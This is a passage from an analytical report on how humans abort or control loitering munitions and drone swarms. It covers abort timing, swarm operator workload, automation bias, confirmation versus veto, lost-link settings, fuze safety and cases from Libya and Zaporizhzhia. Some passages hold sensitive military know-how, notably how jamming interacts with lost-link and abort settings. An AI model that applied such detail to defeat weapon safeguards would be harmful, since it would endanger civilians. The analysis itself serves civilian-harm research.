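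Crews do divert weapons to spare civilians. The Department of Defense's law-of-war manual, as quoted by Just Security, says that aircrews have redirected munitions when concerns about civilians became "unexpectedly apparent". Schmitt and King write that American and allied forces did this in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and that the Israeli Air Force does it too. These statements are general, and public accounts that give the date, the place and the seconds left before impact are hard to find. Armed forces usually classify the detailed instructions. A successful diversion also leaves no deaths to investigate, so the public record probably overrepresents failures.

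By 2015, American crews had reportedly waved off Switchblades more than a dozen times to prevent civilian casualties. The military had sent over 4,000 Switchblades to Afghanistan by the end of 2014, so wave-offs may have been rare, but nobody can calculate a rate without the number fired. The count also doesn't separate munitions that were still searching from those already diving, and it leaves out attempts that came too late. It is evidence that crews use the function, but tells us very little about how well the function works in the last seconds.

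Reports give more detail about failures to stop an attack in time. On 26 March 2018 a British Reaper drone fired on a vehicle carrying Islamic State fighters in eastern Syria and killed a civilian motorcyclist. BBC News' *Syria war* reports that he crossed the target area at the last minute and was the first civilian casualty of the campaign that the Ministry of Defence admitted, after more than 1,600 strikes in Syria and Iraq. According to Forces News, the strike targeted three fighters, and analysts later concluded that the motorcyclist was not a member of the group.

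A motorcycle heading for the target at 50 km/h covers 74 metres in the 5.3 seconds that the first example allows for the whole abort. A rider who would be caught in the strike could therefore still be 74 metres away when the abort has to begin. At that moment, a drone flying at 25 metres a second with a 60-degree camera pointed at the target sees about 76 metres to either side of it. A rider approaching from the side would be at the very edge of the picture, and the view narrows as the drone closes in.

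Satellite control leaves less time to stop an attack. A command takes 1.2 seconds to reach a Reaper by satellite, according to the reference article *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper*. If the video takes as long to come back, the total link delay is 2.4 seconds instead of 0.3. In the first example, this would cut the spare time at 25 metres a second from 2.7 seconds to 0.6.

Some missiles leave hardly any time to abort. Audacy's *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover* describes an attack in Afghanistan on a man riding a motorcycle. The drone crew waited until he reached an empty stretch of road before firing a Hellfire, which would take about five seconds to hit him. The operator in the 40-metres-a-second example had the same amount of time and began at once, but the order still came too late.

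According to Hot Air, an NBC report suggests that a wave-off like the Switchblade's would have prevented the deaths in an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. The crew's drone showed children gathering near the target at the last minute, when it was too late to call off the missile. A later abort point might have saved the children, but only if they came into view early enough for somebody to react. The target was an aid worker whom the Americans had mistaken for an attacker. Aborting the strike would not have corrected that mistake, and a crew that still believed he was a threat could have attacked him again a few minutes later.

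*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents that the American research organisation CNA had analysed. In about half of the Afghan incidents, the military had mistaken civilians for a lawful target. More time to abort during the dive would seldom have prevented these mistakes, because the crew saw what it expected to see. Extra time would matter most for what Lewis and Ilachinski call transient civilian presence, when civilians move into the target area around the time of the attack. They don't report what share of the incidents this caused.

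It does suggest a way to save time. Troops may fixate on the target and miss somebody approaching it, so software could watch the surroundings and raise an alert. If an alert cut the time needed to notice a person and decide from three seconds to two, the operator in the faster example would have 0.7 seconds to spare instead of being 0.3 seconds late. Frequent false alarms would soon cancel that gain, because the operator would have to check each one.

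### Stopping it before the dive

An operator has much more time to abort earlier in the flight. At its loitering speed of 113 km/h, the Switchblade 600 takes about 32 minutes to fly its advertised range of 60 kilometres. An operator who learns halfway there that a family has moved into the target building has about 16 minutes to call off the attack, compared with 5.4 seconds from the start of a 45-degree dive to impact. The claim that the operator can abort is true in both cases, so a reviewer should ask how much time the operator has at each stage.

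An early abort usually has to be based on information from a scout, an aircraft, a phone call or some other outside source, because the target may not yet be in view of the munition's own camera. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* suggests assigning a second drone to scan for passers-by while the first delivers the weapon. In the motorcycle example, a second drone with a view of 300 metres in every direction would show the rider for more than 20 seconds before he reached the target.

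Crews can also wait before they attack. In February 2017, British Tornado crews over Mosul waited for unidentified traffic to move clear of a mortar team before dropping a guided bomb. A loitering munition can delay its attack in the same way for as long as its battery or fuel lasts.

The time available also determines who can give the order to abort. During transit, an operator can call headquarters, describe the problem and wait for an answer. An eight-second dive leaves no time for a ten-second radio call, so the person watching the video needs the authority to abort without asking anyone.

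## Whether the operator knows enough to stop it

The time calculation gave the operator three seconds to notice a problem and decide whether to abort, assuming the problem was visible on screen. It often is when the operator has a live picture from a single munition. But the operator of a swarm usually has no live picture from most of the drones, and so may not see a reason to abort even when the command would arrive in time.

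### Symbols in place of video

An operator who glanced at each of 20 video feeds for three seconds would need a minute to check them all. In that minute, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 1.2 kilometres. Makers therefore leave most of the watching to software. In STM's Kargu swarm, for example, the operator gets alerts "only about potential threats".

Relying on software alerts saves a great deal of work, but the operator then learns only what the software can detect. If developers trained it on three classes of vehicle, it won't raise an alert about children standing beside one. An alert that reads "armoured vehicle" lets the operator check the position against a map, but it doesn't reveal that the vehicle is an ambulance or that its crew is climbing out with raised hands. Recognition software mostly misses facts like these, which are the best reasons to abort.

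The best public description of such a display comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested large swarms, including Northrop Grumman's RISE, in mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the system built by a second team, led by Raytheon BBN.

Its commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. Each drone or ground robot appeared as a symbol, and pointing at one brought up its battery level, radio link, equipment and current task. Hazards appeared as icons, each with a ring showing how far away it could disable a robot. Sounds and a synthetic voice announced new hazards and failed tasks. The commander usually chose a task, such as scouting a building, and let a computer pick the robots for it.

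The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it "not very useful" outdoors. The images were poor, the network had little capacity to spare, and robots kept dropping out of contact. Indoors, the robots had no link. Adams and colleagues also expect that even a few feeds would add to the commander's workload. A still picture of each proposed target would need far less radio capacity and would give the operator something to judge besides the software's label.

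### One commander and about 100 robots

Adams and colleagues studied the programme's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two commanders took turns directing the swarm, usually alone, in shifts of one to three and a half hours. They worked in an upstairs room where they could not see the swarm, and sent it to scout the town, find an important target and secure it. On most of the main test days the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles ready, and added simulated ones to enlarge the swarm. On one of those days a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

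The commanders wore sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Every five seconds, software combined these readings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The 12 shifts produced 12,181 usable estimates, which averaged about 47. Of these, 377 (about 3 percent) reached the overload level. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm, and their evidence is fairly convincing with respect to workload.

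The overload came in bursts when the commander had most to do, so the low average is less reassuring for someone who may have to abort an attack. On the day official visitors came to watch, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible at once, and 16 percent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. After the visitors left, the figure fell below 5 percent. The longest continuous period of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network was failing and the commander was struggling to issue orders.

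Later in that shift, people outside knew something was wrong before the commander could act. The commander launched the swarm at 13:31 in strong wind, and drones of one older model began falling almost immediately. The display had stopped receiving position and status reports. Colleagues were asking for a recall, but the commander couldn't issue one until the reports returned. The commander began ordering the drones home at 13:37. The other commander said "We were flying blind" after another occasion, when the reports were at least half a minute late.

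The commanders could stop a single vehicle quickly by pointing at it, but they described choosing particular vehicles for a task as tedious and error-prone. One commander felt "red lined" when told to launch only simulated drones from a staging area that also held real ones, because a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. An operator who wants to spare one target has to pick out the drones attacking it in a similar way, unless the system can cancel an attack by target.

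The study has two larger limits. Both commanders had helped build the system and had used it for years, so ordinary soldiers might do worse. The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so instead of measuring visual workload, the researchers used an average from a model of a different task, though the commanders probably relied on vision most.

The targets were also much easier to recognise than real ones. The organisers had marked hostile fighters, civilians and explosives with printed square codes that a simple camera could read, so the commander's map could show a civilian as readily as an enemy. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software would make more mistakes, and that displaying its uncertainty might raise the workload. Their study shows that one person can keep about 100 robots busy, but it did not measure whether that person would notice a wrong target.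 Adams told The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step rather than "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

An earlier DARPA contest, in which robot teams searched tunnels for objects, gives some evidence on wrong reports. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes one team that had planned for very little human involvement. At its first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong place. The team then gave the supervisor more control. As the fleet grew, the supervisor's workload rose substantially until the team improved the controls.

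How many drones one person can supervise depends on the task, the display and how the swarm behaves. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished partway through, and asked what colour it was. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, people did worse than when it stayed the same, and several described feeling stressed or panicked.

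The result is only suggestive, because the participants were online volunteers and a real system would flag a missing drone automatically. But a second group of drones often joins just as an attack begins, when the operator most needs to know what each drone is doing. Hunt and colleagues note that heat maps and similar summaries can reduce workload, though operators often still need to examine a single drone when something goes wrong.

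### Trusting the machine's suggestion

An operator who sees only a label and a position has little information to check them against. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. It can cause errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, or errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

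UC Merced's *Study* describes two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone while a robot advised them on whether to fire. The researchers warned them that the robot was limited and could be wrong. Its advice was random, but it still swayed their decisions.

Soldiers may be less likely than civilians to accept an AI's wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually saw an opinion from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, which a careful look could settle, members of the public switched from their own answer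 to the AI's wrong one in 9 percent of the trials analysed. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely to make that mistake.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public, and people who trust their own judgment have less need of advice. But the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though that description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A manufacturer's assurance might have a similar effect on an operator.

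*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of these studies, found aversion to the software rather than bias toward it. The study, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting aid. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence that they distrusted the software, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. When the software explained its recommendations, they distrusted it less and considered the recommendations more thoughtfully.

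According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs make people check the software's output for themselves, which is hard to do when the output is a symbol on a map.

These findings are compatible, because trust depends on who the people are, what is at stake and what they can see. The cadets made their own judgments before receiving advice, and in the easier rounds they could see the evidence. The operator of a swarm typically gets the software's label first and may get nothing else. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Better target recognition could therefore make an operator less likely to catch the mistakes that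 remain.

None of these experiments put anyone in charge of a moving swarm, and evidence from war is disputed. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected fighters in Gaza, described people approving its targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that account is probably wrong. They attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, careful checking by the operator would not have solved the problem, because the commanders had already decided how much error to allow.

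### Waiting for a yes or a no

When an operator must confirm each attack, a wrong attack requires somebody to approve it, an error of commission, but when the operator has only a veto, an error of omission is enough. The operator may fail to veto a wrong attack because they are looking at another part of the map.

Suppose a swarm proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are real and 10 are wrong. The operator has time to examine 60 of them properly and judges nine out of ten correctly, whether the target is real or not. The other 40 get no proper look. These invented figures would give the following averages:

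| Arrangement | Real targets attacked, of 90 | Wrong targets attacked, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation, and the operator refuses whatever there was no time to examine | 49 | 0.6 |
| Confirmation, and the operator approves whatever there was no time to examine | 85 | 4.6 |
| Veto | 85 | 4.6 |
| No human role | 90 | 10 |

Confirmation prevents about four of the wrong attacks that a veto would let through, but only if the operator is willing to withhold approval from targets there is no time to examine. If the operator approves them anyway, perhaps because a commander wants results, confirmation protects no better than a veto. Withholding approval also means that the force forgoes 36 attacks on real targets. And if the operator can see only the software's own label, examining a target helps very little, and the results of all the arrangements move closer to those in the last row.

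Psychological research gives a further reason to prefer confirmation. Kahn and colleagues summarise studies in which people consistently judged harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. An operator who lets the time for a veto run out may therefore feel less responsible than one who presses "approve". This is an inference from general studies of blame, and none of the experiments described here directly compared vetoes with confirmation.

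The number of targets per person matters at least as much as the type of control. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how targeting software affects human judgment from how it affects the scale and speed of attacks. An army that finds targets ten times as fast needs ten times as many checks, even if each check is as careful as before. But staff numbers have been falling. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven targeting system performed as well with 20 people as a unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.

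A single approval can also cover many weapons. In STM's January test, one command sent 20 drones against three targets. This counts as confirmation, but its value depends on whether the operator had looked at all three targets.

### White pickups at Swarm Forge

The Pentagon launched Swarm Forge, its competition to develop autonomous drone swarms, in January with Auterion's three-drone strike in Florida, and later chose 27 participants. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted swarms that could navigate and communicate under jamming, and that it had scheduled a trial, called a Crucible, for 22 to 26 June. The call for proposals did not explicitly address how the programme would resolve the military's open questions about doctrine.

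In June, according to InternetUA's retelling of a Bloomberg article, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic scenario. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups, civilian vehicles parked outside the permitted operating area, and human commanders refused. The account comes from an anonymous defence official, who did not name the companies whose drones made the mistake.

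The official believes that the drones had fallen back on an old recognition pattern, because developers had trained them to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. Armed groups often use Hiluxes, and a white Chevrolet pickup looks much like one from the air. This is a plausible case of software failing in surroundings that differ from its training images, but it rests on one official's belief, and the report mentions no technical investigation.

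Training on Hiluxes could explain why the software took a Chevrolet for a target, but not why a drone proposed a vehicle outside the permitted area. Comparing the pickup's position with the boundary should have ruled it out, however the software classified it. Perhaps the drones calculated the position incorrectly, or perhaps nobody had programmed them to apply the boundary before making a proposal. These faults need different repairs, and better recognition of pickups would fix neither.

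The official described the human role in these trials as "over the loop", meaning that the drones can find and attack a target autonomously but a commander confirms the choice. Because the attack needed confirmation, the commanders could refuse it before the commit point, when no drone had started its dive. If the system had instead attacked unless a commander vetoed it, a commander distracted by another alert might have let the attack on the pickups go ahead.

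The refusal therefore supports having a check before the commit point, but it does not show that a later abort would have worked. A later abort would have required somebody to notice the pickups during the dive, send the order in time and get it through to every drone involved, and nobody had to do this in the incident the official described.

The incident doesn't give a success rate for confirmation either. That would require the number of targets the drones proposed, how many wrong ones the commanders approved and how many real ones they refused. These commanders also had an unusually easy case. The pickups were parked outside a known boundary, which was reason enough to refuse even if the picture was poor, and people running a trial expect mistakes and look for them. It would be much harder to judge a white pickup inside the boundary on the fifth night of an offensive.

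Human review of targets may not be permanent. Lorenz Meier of Auterion told Bloomberg that for now a human commander always reviews a target chosen by AI before allowing a strike. According to the article, the technology can already work without that review. Meier wants his company to be able to supply technology that works this way if customers ask for it, but says whether to use it is a political decision. The Pentagon planned a third trial for September, in which it hoped to launch several drones from a single launcher.

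### When the human is wrong

A human operator can also cause a disaster. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgment. An abort button would not have saved the passengers, because the crew believed they were under attack.

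Tiredness and stress affected the OFFSET commanders too, even though they were not in combat. One rated stress at the top of the scale shortly before the visitors' day began, and reported growing fatigue through the shift. A frightened operator may approve whatever looks like a threat, while one who dreads killing civilians may refuse a valid target, as the Israeli experiments suggest.

Wrongly calling off an attack can use up a munition, reveal where the attackers are, and give the enemy time to move or shoot back. If the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a town, a mistaken abort may also lead to civilian deaths. CSIS argues more broadly that human operators won't be able to keep up with the volume of data and the pace of decisions in future drone warfare. It offers no measurements to support this, and the OFFSET study suggests otherwise about workload, though not about judging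 targets.

These objections are strongest when delay is deadly, as in defence against incoming missiles. They are weaker when a swarm is hunting for parked vehicles, because a crew that wrongly refuses a truck can often attack it later, while nobody can undo a strike on a family's pickup. The Vincennes case also supports adding more checks. A system could require both the person and the software to agree before an attack. That would protect people from a panicked crew and from a drone trained on the wrong pickups, but it would let more real targets escape.

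Indirect experiments and one well-reported incident suggest that requiring an operator to confirm each target is safer for most swarm attacks than relying on the operator to abort, provided that the operator gets a usable picture of each target and has time to refuse. A direct test would give the same crews the same swarm under both arrangements, hide civilian vehicles among the targets, and run for several hours. The organisers would count the wrong targets the crews let through and the real ones they rejected.

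## What a drone does after an abort or a lost link

After an operator calls off an attack, the armed drone is still in the air. Makers advertise most loitering munitions as having an "abort/wave-off" capability, according to the academic study *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*. Either word can mean several different manoeuvres, with very different consequences for the people below.

| What the drone does | For | Against |
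|---|---|---|
| Climbs and waits for orders | The operator can look again and resume the attack | It remains a threat, drains its battery and needs a working link |
| Returns home | The crew keeps the munition | A live warhead flies back to friendly troops, and the enemy may follow it |
| Lands at a safe point | The warhead stays away from the crew | Somebody has to collect it, and a child may find it first |
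| Dives into empty ground | The threat ends within seconds, even on a nearly flat battery | Somebody has to know that the ground is empty |
| Destroys itself in the air | The enemy gets no working weapon to reuse | Fragments fall on whoever is below |
| Carries on with the attack | Jamming cannot save the target | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Having the drone climb and wait is attractive when the operator only has doubts about the attack. But if the drone chooses its own targets, a reviewer has to ask whether an abort also suspends the search. If it doesn't, software that mistook a bus for a target may select it again on the next pass, because the bus still looks the same.

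The table includes carrying on, which is not an abort, because the designer also chooses from this list what the drone does when it loses its link.

### Whether silence means stop or go

Some civilian drone software lets the owner choose before the flight how the drone will respond to a lost link. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists options to ignore the loss, hold position, return, land, stop the motors or shut down the flight controls. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, the manual for a similar system, includes an option to continue an automatic mission. These manuals don't describe how any particular weapon behaves, but they show that changing the response can be as simple as changing a setting.

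Whoever chooses a drone's lost-link setting decides what it does when the operator can no longer reach it. Suppose an operator has approved an attack on an armoured vehicle, and a jammer cuts the link after the drone has started its dive. The drone hits the vehicle if it was set to continue and turns away if it was set to climb.

Neither aborting nor continuing after a lost link is right for every attack. Any defender with a jammer can turn away drones that are set to abort when they lose their link. Setting them to continue prevents this, but the operator then loses the power to abort once the enemy starts jamming.

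One compromise is to let a drone that loses its link finish an attack on a target a person has already chosen, but not select and attack new ones. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive set this rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The 2023 directive that replaced it omits this rule from the corresponding paragraph. The department now has a more general rule that a weapon unable to complete an attack within the intended time and area must end it or get further input from the operator. Losing the link doesn't by itself put a drone outside those limits, but a drone that can't meet them and has no link would have to end the attack, because it can't get that input.

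Even a drone set to abort on a lost link needs time to detect the loss. The PX4 autopilot waits for a timeout and then, by default, usually holds for a while before carrying out the chosen action. Suppose an attack drone aborts after five seconds of silence and needs one second to turn away. At 25 metres a second, it will still hit the target if the link fails within the last 150 metres. A shorter timeout would help, but brief radio dropouts would then cancel more good attacks. ArduPilot's manual also warns that some cheap receivers keep repeating the last command after they lose the signal. The autopilot then cannot detect the loss, so the lost-link setting never takes effect.

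If the link comes back, an ArduPilot drone that has started flying home keeps doing so until the pilot changes its mode. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in August 2026, argues for similar caution with weapons. He says a weapon should lose its permission to attack as soon as its link or sensors become unreliable, and regain it only after sustained good evidence, fresh operator input or both. Otherwise an enemy could interfere with the weapon intermittently to influence when it is allowed to attack.

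Oktenli considers the objection that enemies would jam all the time to protect themselves. He replies that a weapon without permission to attack could still navigate, track a target or go to a designated area. The drone would then still have some use, but a commander who adopts his rule has to accept that the target remains safe for as long as the jamming lasts.

### Kargu's "cancel" and "return" buttons

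The Kargu is a quadcopter weighing about seven kilograms that one soldier can operate. STM's current brochure, *KARGU*, lists a 1.4-kilogram warhead with 840 metal fragments for use against people and a 1.1-kilogram warhead for piercing armour. It also lists "Mission abort and return home capabilities" and a "Precision Landing Sensor". STM's product page, also titled *KARGU*, calls the drone reusable because of the abort and return functions.

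A video from a customer, Azerbaijan's defence ministry, supports the claim that the controls exist. Binnie (2024), in *Kargu loitering munition used in Azerbaijan exercise*, a report for Janes, describes the video, in which a soldier launches a Kargu. The control unit has buttons labelled "cancel" and "return" in Azerbaijani, but Binnie doesn't report anybody pressing either button. The video is weak evidence even that the attack it appears to show took place, because the footage jumps just before the explosion, which looked too large for the Kargu's warhead.

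STM doesn't state how late in the final dive the operator can cancel. Its brochure gives a maximum attack speed of 150 km/h, or about 42 metres a second, slightly faster than the drone in the earlier timing example whose operator pressed abort too late. The brochure also doesn't answer the earlier questions about swarms and jamming, or state whether the drone returns by itself when it loses the link.

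STM's *KARGUFPV*, the brochure for a related but smaller attack drone, advertises a "Safe Manually Return-to-Home Function". If an operator has to start the return over the radio, the drone needs some other response to a lost link. The brochure also lists "Emergency Mode Management", which might include such a response, but doesn't explain the term.

The Kargu's advertised responses have changed. MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) reproduces an early feature list that includes "In-flight mission abort and emergency self-destruction" but not return home. A later catalogue, STM's *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, lists return home but no self-destruction for the Kargu, as does the current brochure. Yet Army Recognition's *Turkish company STM exports first Kargu kamikaze drone equipped with new warhead* lists abort, self-destruction and return home. STM may have removed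 self-destruction or just stopped advertising it. A buyer has to find out which, and whether a lost link can trigger self-destruction.

### How long the drone can wait

The battery limits how long a drone can wait before it must return. STM lists the Kargu's endurance as up to 30 minutes, its range as 10 kilometres with an external antenna, and its cruising speed as 72 km/h (20 metres a second). Flying 10 kilometres and back at that speed takes nearly 17 minutes, which leaves about 13 minutes for searching and waiting. At 15 metres a second, the round trip takes about 22 minutes and leaves about 8.

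Wind reduces this further. If the drone has endurance *E*, flies a distance *d* at airspeed *v*, and meets a wind of speed *w* along its route, then

waiting time = *E* − *d*/(*v* + *w*) − *d*/(*v* − *w*)

The wind's effects on the two legs don't cancel out, because the drone spends longer flying against the wind than with it. The highest wind in this table, 10 metres a second, is the Kargu's published limit.

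| Airspeed | Wind | Out and back | Time left to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | None | 16.7 min | 13.3 min |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s | 17.8 min | 12.2 min |
| 20 m/s | 10 m/s | 22.2 min | 7.8 min |
| 15 m/s | None | 22.2 min | 7.8 min |
| 15 m/s | 5 m/s | 25.0 min | 5.0 min |
| 15 m/s | 10 m/s | 40.0 min | It cannot get back |

The wind's direction changes how much battery the drone needs when it turns for home, but not the waiting time. At 20 metres a second, the flight home takes 5.6 minutes with the strongest wind behind the drone and 16.7 minutes against it. If the crew always turned the drone back with nine minutes of battery left, the drone would get home in still air, but against that wind it would come down 4.6 kilometres short, still carrying its warhead.

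Software can calculate when a drone must turn back. The PX4 autopilot has a function that compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to return, and starts the return when the two are equal. According to its manual, the function never triggers, and gives no warning, if the autopilot has no estimate of the remaining flight time. The estimate can be missing because nobody has entered the battery's capacity.

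The figures in the table are also optimistic because they leave out take-off, landing and any safety reserve. A cold or ageing battery may not last 30 minutes, and climbing back up after an aborted dive uses more power. With STM's radio-seeking sensor fitted, endurance falls to 25 minutes, so the longest wait at 10 kilometres is about 8 minutes in still air and under 3 in the strongest wind.

Once a drone can no longer return safely, an abort can still spare the target, but the crew will probably lose the drone or have to recover it from a field. This gives them a reason to accept a doubtful target, since refusing it no longer saves the drone. No published experiment has measured how strong that temptation is. A display that shows the time left for a safe return would at least let the crew make difficult decisions while the drone can still come back.

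### Bringing a live warhead home

A *fuze* is the device that sets off a warhead and, until then, keeps it from exploding. It starts in a safe state and becomes *armed* during or after launch. To prevent accidental arming, the US Department of Defense's design standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different conditions, according to the copy on eMilSpec, a website of military specifications. At least one feature must depend on something that happens after the launch has begun. These features protect the crew as the drone leaves, but a crew that wants the drone back also needs a fuze that can return to its safe state.

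Many fuzes can't be made safe again once armed. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* explains that an armed mechanical fuze stays armed forever, even if it fails to explode, while an electronic fuze becomes safe when it loses power. Northrop Grumman is promoting electronic fuzes, and a competitor's product suggests that it overstates the contrast. ASDNews' *Teledyne FLIR Defense Unveils Rogue 1 Loitering Munition System* (2024) reports that the Rogue 1, an American munition that takes off vertically, has a mechanical interrupt so that crews can recover and reuse it after an abort. According to Shephard Media's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (2025), the operator can disarm it during or after the flight, and a visual indicator shows when it is safe to approach. These are Teledyne FLIR's claims, but they cover every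 step needed to recover a returning munition safely.

STM advertises "Highly Reliable Fuze Designs" for the Kargu but doesn't say whether an armed fuze can be made safe again. The landing sensor is no evidence that it can, because a drone can land accurately with a live warhead. The fragmentation warhead has a proximity fuze, which works without contact, so a warhead that was still armed might explode as the drone landed beside its crew.

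A reviewer can't necessarily rely on an existing safety certificate either. Breiner and Ferran (2024), in *L-297 Loitering Munitions*, a report from NATO's munitions safety centre, found that no existing safety programme suited weapons that crews can retrieve and reuse well. They knew of no loitering munition developed to airworthiness standards, and they drafted a procedure for choosing the tests each type needs.

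Drones can injure their own crews. Ukrinform's *Defective Russian drones explode during takeoff in Kherson region* relays a claim by ATESH, a partisan group fighting Russia, that Russian drones were losing contact and exploding at take-off, and had injured two operators. ATESH has an obvious interest in spreading such stories. The reported explosions happened at take-off, but a returning drone poses the same kind of danger to people who may think the mission is over.

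The launch point may also be the wrong place for the drone to return to. An enemy who follows the drone can find the crew, so a separate landing point is often safer. The crew may have moved, too. Yaylali reports in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* that a European NATO country will have both weapons fitted to armoured vehicles. A vehicle that launches a Kargu and drives off at 30 km/h is 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes. The drone then needs an updated landing point, which it can't receive if the link is down.

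Finding the way back is harder without satellite signals. Mark's *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* describes a US Army Shadow drone that didn't return automatically, as expected, after losing its link. With PX4, a drone without a valid global position can't use its return mode and tries to land instead. ArduPilot also switches from returning to landing when satellite positioning is unusable. If a weapon worked the same way, jamming both its radio link and satellite navigation would make it land where it was instead of returning home, possibly beside the target and with the warhead still attached.

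On its product page, STM advertises equipment that lets the Kargu carry out dive attacks while satellite signals are jammed, but doesn't mention returning under the same conditions. An STM catalogue does offer one method, an optional radio-seeking sensor that can follow a friendly radio beam back to a landing place. But somebody has to transmit that beam, and an enemy with a similar sensor could follow it to the same place.

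### Munitions that do not come back

A munition with enough battery to fly back may still have no way to land. STM's Alpagu is a small winged munition that a crew fires from a launcher. At its cruising speed of 21 metres a second, it could fly to its full range of 8 kilometres and back in just under 13 minutes, within its endurance of about 15 minutes. But the catalogue lists abort and self-destruction instead of return home, and describes no way of landing. The brochure for a newer version, STM's *ALPAGU B*, lists only "Mission abort and emergency modes", with no description of what they do.

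The original Spike Firefly is much easier to recover. It takes off and lands vertically, and its control range is only 1.5 kilometres in open country. At 17 metres a second, it can fly out and back in about three minutes of its 15-minute flight time. For a Shahed-type one-way attack drone, by contrast, adding a return flight would at least halve the strike range. Calling off a one-way drone's attack therefore usually means choosing where the drone will crash or explode, if it can receive an order at all.

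A drone's self-destruct mechanism can fail. If it works 95 percent of the time, aborting 20 drones leaves one live warhead on the ground on average. The American fuze standard requires self-destruction only where it suits the weapon's requirements, so an assessor can't assume that a munition has it.

Drones that crash without exploding are already a danger. OSMP (2025), a database of munitions photographs, records an unexploded one-way attack drone in Al-Fashir, Sudan, with what appears to be its warhead broken off. In Ukraine, The Public's *The cause remains unknown* reports a warning from prosecutors in the Cherkasy region that a crashed drone may still have a live warhead, which can explode after a delay. Northrop Grumman's paper says electronic fuzes present no problem with unexploded munitions. But the explosive remains even if the fuze becomes safe, and a farmer who finds the drone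 can't tell which kind of fuze it has.

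## Libya 2020 and Zaporizhzhia 2026: what the evidence shows about human control

A crashed attack drone may be the best evidence of whether its crew could have called off the attack. Investigators recovered such evidence in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia after an attack in July 2026 that killed three people. The public evidence for the better-known case, an attack in Libya in 2020, is mostly a short passage in a UN report.

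News reports have presented both the 2020 attack in Libya and the 2026 attack in Zaporizhzhia as attacks by drones that chose their own targets. To judge whether anyone could have stopped such an attack, an investigator has to establish what the drone could do by itself, how its crew used it that day, and whether an order could still reach it. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a pilot may have been steering a drone by hand even though it had target recognition, or may have been watching but unable to intervene after the link failed.

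### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

In April 2019, forces loyal to commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-backed government. The government's forces, using Turkish weapons, began a counter-offensive in March 2020 and drove Haftar's troops back. A UN Panel of Experts described the campaign a year later in a 548-page report. Rešlová reprints the few relevant sentences in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

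The experts wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons, such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without requiring a data link to the operator, which the experts called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The "or" leaves it unclear which kind of weapon carried out any particular attack. A drone that doesn't require a link may still have one. A crew could have launched a Kargu that was able to attack by itself, watched its video throughout and picked the target by hand, and the experts' description of its capability would still be correct. The passage doesn't establish whether the links were working, who picked the targets or whether anyone tried to abort.

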